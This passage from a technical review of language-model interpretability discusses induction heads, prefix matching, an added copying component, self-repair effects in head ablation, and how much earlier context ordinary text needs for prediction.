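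The experiment also suggests that much of the usual fall in loss over a text comes from exact repetition. The HAPAX model predicted the 500th token worse than the 50th on average. On texts in which neither token completed a repeated pair, its loss did fall, by slightly more than the ordinary model's, so models can also learn to use context in other ways. The gain on these unrepeated tokens is partly expected, because the HAPAX model was trained only on such tokens.

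### Why some prefix matching survived

The HAPAX model still had heads that attended to the right successor. Its ten highest prefix-matching scores averaged 40 percent, versus 61 percent in the ordinary model, and one head scored close to 100 percent.

Şahin and colleagues suggest that the model develops previous-token heads for other reasons, such as joining the pieces of a word, and that later heads can then pick up information about previous tokens without being trained to copy. To test this, they took a layer's output from the ordinary model after 5,000 steps, when the layer contained previous-token heads, and inserted it into the same model at its random starting weights. The highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122.

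All the heads that scored above 0.10 in this test were among the top five in the fully trained ordinary model, so some heads are predisposed to match prefixes from the start. But the effect is small, and a score of 0.122 is far below the scores in the trained HAPAX model.

The exclusion rule is another possible explanation. At every position that counts towards the loss, the right answer is a token that has never followed the current token before. The rule therefore penalises copying as well as removing the reward for it, so a head that finds the earlier successors and makes them less likely would improve the model's predictions.

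The evidence fits this explanation. Şahin and colleagues removed the ten strongest prefix-matching heads one at a time and found that six had been lowering the probability of the correct token on repeated random sequences. The HAPAX model also became worse at repeating natural text as training went on.

### Moving the copying elsewhere

A model can also have few induction heads because another component copies for them. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, added a copying component after the last layer. It compares the vector at the current position with the vectors at all earlier positions, and converts the comparisons into weights $\alpha_t(\tau)$. The probability of copying token $v$ is the total weight on the positions where $v$ occurred:

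$$p_{\text{copy}}(v) = \sum_{\tau \le t,\; x_\tau = v} \alpha_t(\tau).$$

The final prediction mixes this with the model's usual prediction:

$$p(v) = (1-\lambda_t)\, p_{\text{usual}}(v) + \lambda_t\, p_{\text{copy}}(v).$$

The model learns when to copy by adjusting $\lambda_t$, without any separate training signal for copying.

Models with 1.7 billion parameters had four induction heads with the copying component and 13 to 15 without it. A head counted as an induction head if it scored above 0.3 on sequences of 64 random tokens repeated once. Models that had the component and could attend to the whole text in at least some layers still copied almost perfectly at every length tested. On blocks of 1,024 tokens, the ordinary model with full attention had a loss of 13.8, worse than the 10.8 expected from uniform guessing.

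The number of induction heads is therefore a poor predictor of how well a model copies. These models still rely on matching, but much of it now happens outside the attention heads. The vectors the component compares can contain information from many earlier tokens, so its design doesn't determine how many tokens have to match.

The component also improved predictions of tokens that the model didn't copy. Godey and Artzi attribute this mainly to the component's effect on training. The usual output layer loses over 99 percent of the training signal before it reaches the rest of the network, and the copying component gives the signal another path. When they blocked this path, most of the benefit disappeared. The overall gain in performance therefore doesn't measure how useful copying is.

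### How removal can mislead

The loss of performance after removing a head can understate what the head contributed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed one attention layer, another layer's effect increased. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) shows how to measure this compensation. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3.

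This needn't involve a backup that switches on. Suppose an induction head adds 2 to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.5. Removing the head removes the response too, so the logit falls by only 1.5. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found this kind of standing opposition in four models that had to judge statements true or false. They varied the signal from one or two important neurons gradually, and measured how the contribution of later components changed:

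$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. A negative $\gamma$ means the component opposes the signal. The response was close to a straight line, whereas a backup that switched on only after a loss would produce a bend. Of 81 components, 68 had a clear slope, and 52 of these opposed the signal. Ahmad and colleagues chose components linked to words for truth and falsehood and did not study induction heads, so the proportion may differ elsewhere.

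Replacing a head's output with its average can also give later layers unfamiliar input. Random-head controls address this only partly, because an output that varies a lot is further from its average than one that is nearly constant. Yin and Steinhardt got similar results when they replaced outputs with zeros or with another head's output, so unfamiliar input is a less likely explanation for their findings.

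Blocking a head's induction pattern can hurt accuracy more than removing the head. In InternLM2-20B, blocking the pattern in the top 3 percent of heads lowered accuracy on the letter task to 61.2 percent, while accuracy was 72.5 percent with the same heads removed. The blocked heads still had to attend to other tokens and may have copied misleading information from them.

Some measures improve even when the model gets worse. Olsson and colleagues found that removing most heads other than induction heads *increased* the model's in-context learning score. The model became worse at ordinary prediction, so context could improve its predictions more.

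Removing induction heads can also make a model repeat itself more. In an informal experiment on GPT-2 small, removing the six strongest induction heads raised a measure of local repetition by 0.31 on average, while removing other heads changed it by −0.02. After "The capital of India is", the model's top prediction changed from "home" to "India". Repetition peaked with about four heads removed, then declined as more were removed. The experiment didn't establish the cause, but other parts of the model can evidently promote words that have just occurred, so more repetition doesn't necessarily mean more induction.

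### How much context ordinary text needs

All of these experiments change how a model uses its context. Another approach leaves the model unchanged and shortens the text. Kim (2026), in *Polynomial Context-Truncation Sensitivity in Autoregressive Language Models*, compared the full prediction with the prediction from only the last $w$ tokens, using total variation distance (0 for identical predictions, 1 for no overlap). In Qwen2.5-0.5B, with windows of 2 to 256 tokens, this distance shrank roughly in proportion to $w^{-0.44}$ for books and $w^{-0.38}$ for Python code. Doubling the window reduces the distance by only about a quarter, and halving the distance takes a window about five or six times as long. The decline was also gradual in three other models, so there is no window size, whether two tokens or a few dozen, beyond which earlier text stops mattering.

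For Llama-3-8B, the two tests that Vakilian and colleagues used gave very different shares of cases in which recent tokens were enough:

| Text | Recent tokens | Right token clearly first | Whole prediction close to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government reports | Up to 96 | 75% | 36% |
| News | Up to 64 | 81% | 45% |
| Wikipedia | Up to 64 | 78% | 32% |

These measurements concern how far back the useful information is, which is a different quantity from match length:

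| Prediction | Distance to the information | Match length |
|---|---|---|
| "Obama" after "Barack", learned in training | 1 token | 0 |
| The rest of a name last seen 400 tokens back, found by its first token | About 400 tokens | 1 |
| The same name, when two tokens are needed to tell it from another | About 400 tokens | 2 |

A prediction that needs only the last 96 tokens may still depend on induction if those tokens include a repeated sequence. Shortening the text removes any earlier matches, but it also removes information about topic, style and speakers, so the slow decline Kim measured can't be attributed to induction alone.
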